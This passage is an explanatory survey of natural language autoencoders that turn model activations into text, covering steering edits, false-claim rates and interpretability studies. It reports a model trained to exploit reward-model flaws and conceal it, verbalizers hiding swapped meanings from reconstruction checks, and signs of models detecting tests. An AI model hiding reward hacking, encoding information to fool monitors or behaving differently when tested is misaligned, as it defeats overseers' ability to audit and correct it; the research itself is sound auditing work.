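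Training doesn't work if both models start as plain copies, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

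The squared error doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while FVE went up. The explanations are in ordinary English because of the warm start and a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style.

### Evidence that the explanations are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited some explanations to see whether the primary model's behaviour would change to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it usually rhymed this with "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then had the reconstructor rebuild activations from both versions. They added the difference between the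 two rebuilt activations to Claude's own activation. When the addition was large enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and the edit worked as intended about half the time.

This could just mean that adding "mouse" to an activation makes Claude more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit hadn't mentioned any particular number. However, the set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

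Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affects Claude's choice but think these results show less than they seem to, because the edit may work like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. Claude would respond to such an instruction whether the original activation represented a belief, a record of the prompt or a tendency to give certain answers.

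The discovery of a fault in Claude's training data is stronger evidence, because people could confirm it without the autoencoder. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the prompt contained any obvious clue. This made the researchers suspect that the training data included foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They searched the data and found such conversations.

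Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether the explanations help an AI agent find a hidden fault. The agent examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had trained on a made-up academic paper about flaws in reward models, the models that score an AI's responses during training. This version had then learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. One sign was that it added chocolate to recipes. When the agent could read the explanations but not the training data, it found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the explanations, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for studying the model's internal states.

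This is a real advantage, though the agent still failed most of the time. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had learned about the made-up paper too and may have drawn some of the answer from what it had learned rather than from the activations. That hardly matters to an auditor who just wants to find the fault, but it weakens the result as evidence that verbalizers read activations accurately. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder that read a later layer mentioned some of the odd behaviours but never the motive.

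Two later studies provide better controls. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used secret-word models like those in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and explained only the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the altered models.

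In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of these questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations therefore gave Qwen information that it couldn't report from the text. Part of the benefit may come from the verbalizer's extra training, which the ordinary copy of Qwen didn't have. There was also less to gain with a more capable model, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

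### How often the explanations are false

The explanations also contain many false statements. In the rhyme experiment, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare claims from the Opus 4.6 explanations with the original texts.

| Type of claim | Example | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
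| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a certain quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the subject. For instance, one explanation named a real collection of Joseon records that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes. They also put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those claims were more likely to be true.

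The researchers then tested whether the reconstructor could pick out the false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim usually worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results varied so much that the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". If training rewarded true claims more than false ones, the share of false claims should also have fallen as training went on, but it stayed roughly the same.

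All of these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can look up. An explanation may also state that Claude suspects a trick or plans to mislead someone, which can't be looked up in a transcript. The error rates for claims about the text are a reason to be cautious about such statements, but they don't show how often those are wrong.

### Training on deliberately false descriptions

If reconstruction forced explanations to be true, an autoencoder that started with false descriptions should gradually correct them. In 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder normally. For another, they told Claude to work out what the model would be thinking about and write something related but completely false. The training was otherwise the same.

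They then ran 1,000 new texts through both systems. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and judged how many were *plausible*, meaning true of the text, with partial credit for claims that were partly right.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
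| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false descriptions seriously hurt the second autoencoder's reconstructions at first. By the end of training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as the normal autoencoder, although more than 99% of its claims were still false. Training also made the normal autoencoder's claims less accurate.

Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In a separate test, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start. The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of training. Because the sentence was the same in every explanation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and training does not discourage the verbalizer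 from writing one that does.

The researchers suggest two explanations, which could both be true, for how the reconstructor could still use such false text. First, a few true fragments may supply most of the information it uses. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it was supposed to write only falsehoods. When the researchers trained another autoencoder using only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the original text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

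This was a small test of one fairly old model, and it used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for the same model. Even the normal version was much less accurate than the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, so a larger model might recover better from a false start. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder rebuilt activations less well than either of the small ones, with an FVE of only 0.61, but it made far more true claims. FVE figures for different models aren't strictly comparable, but choosing between these systems by FVE would have meant choosing a less accurate one.

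### How a false description can rebuild the right activation

To see how the second explanation could work, suppose the bank's model has an activation of +1 when it refuses someone for missed payments and −1 when it refuses them for high card balances, and the two kinds of refusal are equally common. The verbalizer swaps the reasons, writing "high card balances" for +1 and "missed payments" for −1. The reconstructor has trained only on this verbalizer's text, so it has learned to output +1 whenever it is given "high card balances".

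The average activation is 0, so always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1. The reconstructor's error is 0, so FVE is 1 − 0 / 1 = 1, a perfect score, although every explanation is false. Suppose the bank then tries a separate reconstructor trained on correct descriptions. It outputs −1 when the activation is +1, and +1 when it is −1. Its squared error is therefore always 4, and FVE falls to 1 − 4 / 1 = −3, which exposes the swap.

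Rewording the explanations would not expose the swap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and FVE dropped only slightly. This is good evidence that the verbalizer wasn't encoding hidden information in its choice or order of words. But if someone rewrote "high card balances" as "large debts on credit cards", the bank's reconstructor would probably still output +1, because the swap is in the meaning.

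Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes like this in small artificial experiments where the true content of every activation was known. The codes developed in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto changed one statement at a time to see whether the reconstruction got worse. For the types of statement that carried a code, the change made the reconstruction worse in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with an independent one. Changing true statements made it worse with both.

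Dingeto also examined a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. It reconstructed activations well, but changing a specific claim to a false alternative made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases in a check where the activation did contain the topic. Still, paraphrasing the explanations did little to lower the reconstruction score, while masking their main words made it collapse, so the score seems to depend on the general subject rather than the details. Many of the details weren't in the activation, and the verbalizer had presumably filled them in, as the verbalizers did in the tests with fictional people.

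### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even an explanation with no false details about the text can be wrong about the model. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first is that the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

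A second model may be able to reconstruct what an explanation describes even if the explanation makes false claims about it. Similarly, a witness may describe a suspect's coat well enough for the police to pick him out of a crowd, but be completely wrong about what he did.

Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the system did. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mostly as confirmation that the two models were working together, not that the descriptions were good.

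Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use explanations to suggest hypotheses and then check them by other means, as they did with the Russian replies. They don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. Šekrst and Geld object that this approach fails where people most need it. A main use of the method is finding out whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reported signs of this suspicion in the explanations for 26% of problems in a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the signs generally became less common. But the same might happen if the activation recorded only that a prompt looked artificial, and Claude had no belief about being tested.

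The objection is fair, but the claim can still be tested. A model that believes it is being tested should behave differently in some ways from one that merely registers unusual formatting, and researchers can look for those differences. As an easy first step, Šekrst and Geld themselves propose editing only the part of the explanation about the model's purpose and rerunning the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score provides no support for that part. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference to the primary model's activation, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Šekrst and Geld would also present the two parts of each explanation separately and mark the part about purpose as a hypothesis until it has passed such a test.

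### Attempts to make the explanations more accurate

One remedy is to reward the verbalizer for true statements as well as for good reconstruction. A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, describes doing this for names of people and things, using Qwen 3.6-27B. The verbalizer wrote fewer false names, and the activations could still be recovered from its text. This suggests that the false names had been one of several ways to convey the same information. But the reward depended only on whether a name appeared in the original text, so the verbalizer could still make false statements about a person or thing named there.

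Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to check a wider range of claims. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false statements, but mainly because they had become vague. For example, one explanation described a text about an event for students of Korean as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". When they applied the reward only for the last 50 rounds, claims about the text became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The main drawback was that the explanations less often mentioned ideas that the researchers had added to the activations.

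The judge gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because it had no way to check them. A verbalizer that has learned to be accurate about the text could therefore be as unreliable as before about the model's reasons. It might even be more misleading, since a reader who finds the details about the text correct is likely to trust the rest.

Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make explanations more useful either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every measure of usefulness improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and how Qwen had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more. They also tested whether the explanations could show whether a misleading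 hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer, a question similar to an applicant's about why the bank refused her. Neither longer training nor a better design made much difference to the results.

A verbalizer can also raise its score by copying the original text. One of their designs received the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens, and its explanations repeated about 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard design. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64. An explanation that does little more than quote the text can therefore score about as well as some of Anthropic's.

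*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) identifies a problem with the squared error. The reconstructor must output a single activation, and the average of the possible activations minimizes its expected error. For example, an explanation might leave three possible values, −1, 0 and 1, with −1 and 1 equally likely. Adding a sentence that rules out 0 would give a reader important information, but the reconstructor's best guess would still be 0, so the verbalizer gets no reward for adding it. The paper proposes a version called Flow-NLA that does not depend on a single guess.

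Dingeto changes the primary model instead. During training, a set of simple classifiers learns to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. Anyone can then check an explanation with a new linear probe that was not trained on the verbalizer's text. On a small language model, Pythia-160M, such a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. When Dingeto edited false explanations to get the best possible reconstruction score, the probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.95. Without this training, the AUC fell to 0.51, no better than chance.

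A bank that trained its own language model could use this method to keep "missed payments" and "card balances" readable, then reject any explanation that the probe contradicts. But it would have to choose the facts before training. Nobody at Anthropic would have thought to list half-translated conversations, and the verbalizer's unprompted references to Russian led the researchers to them.
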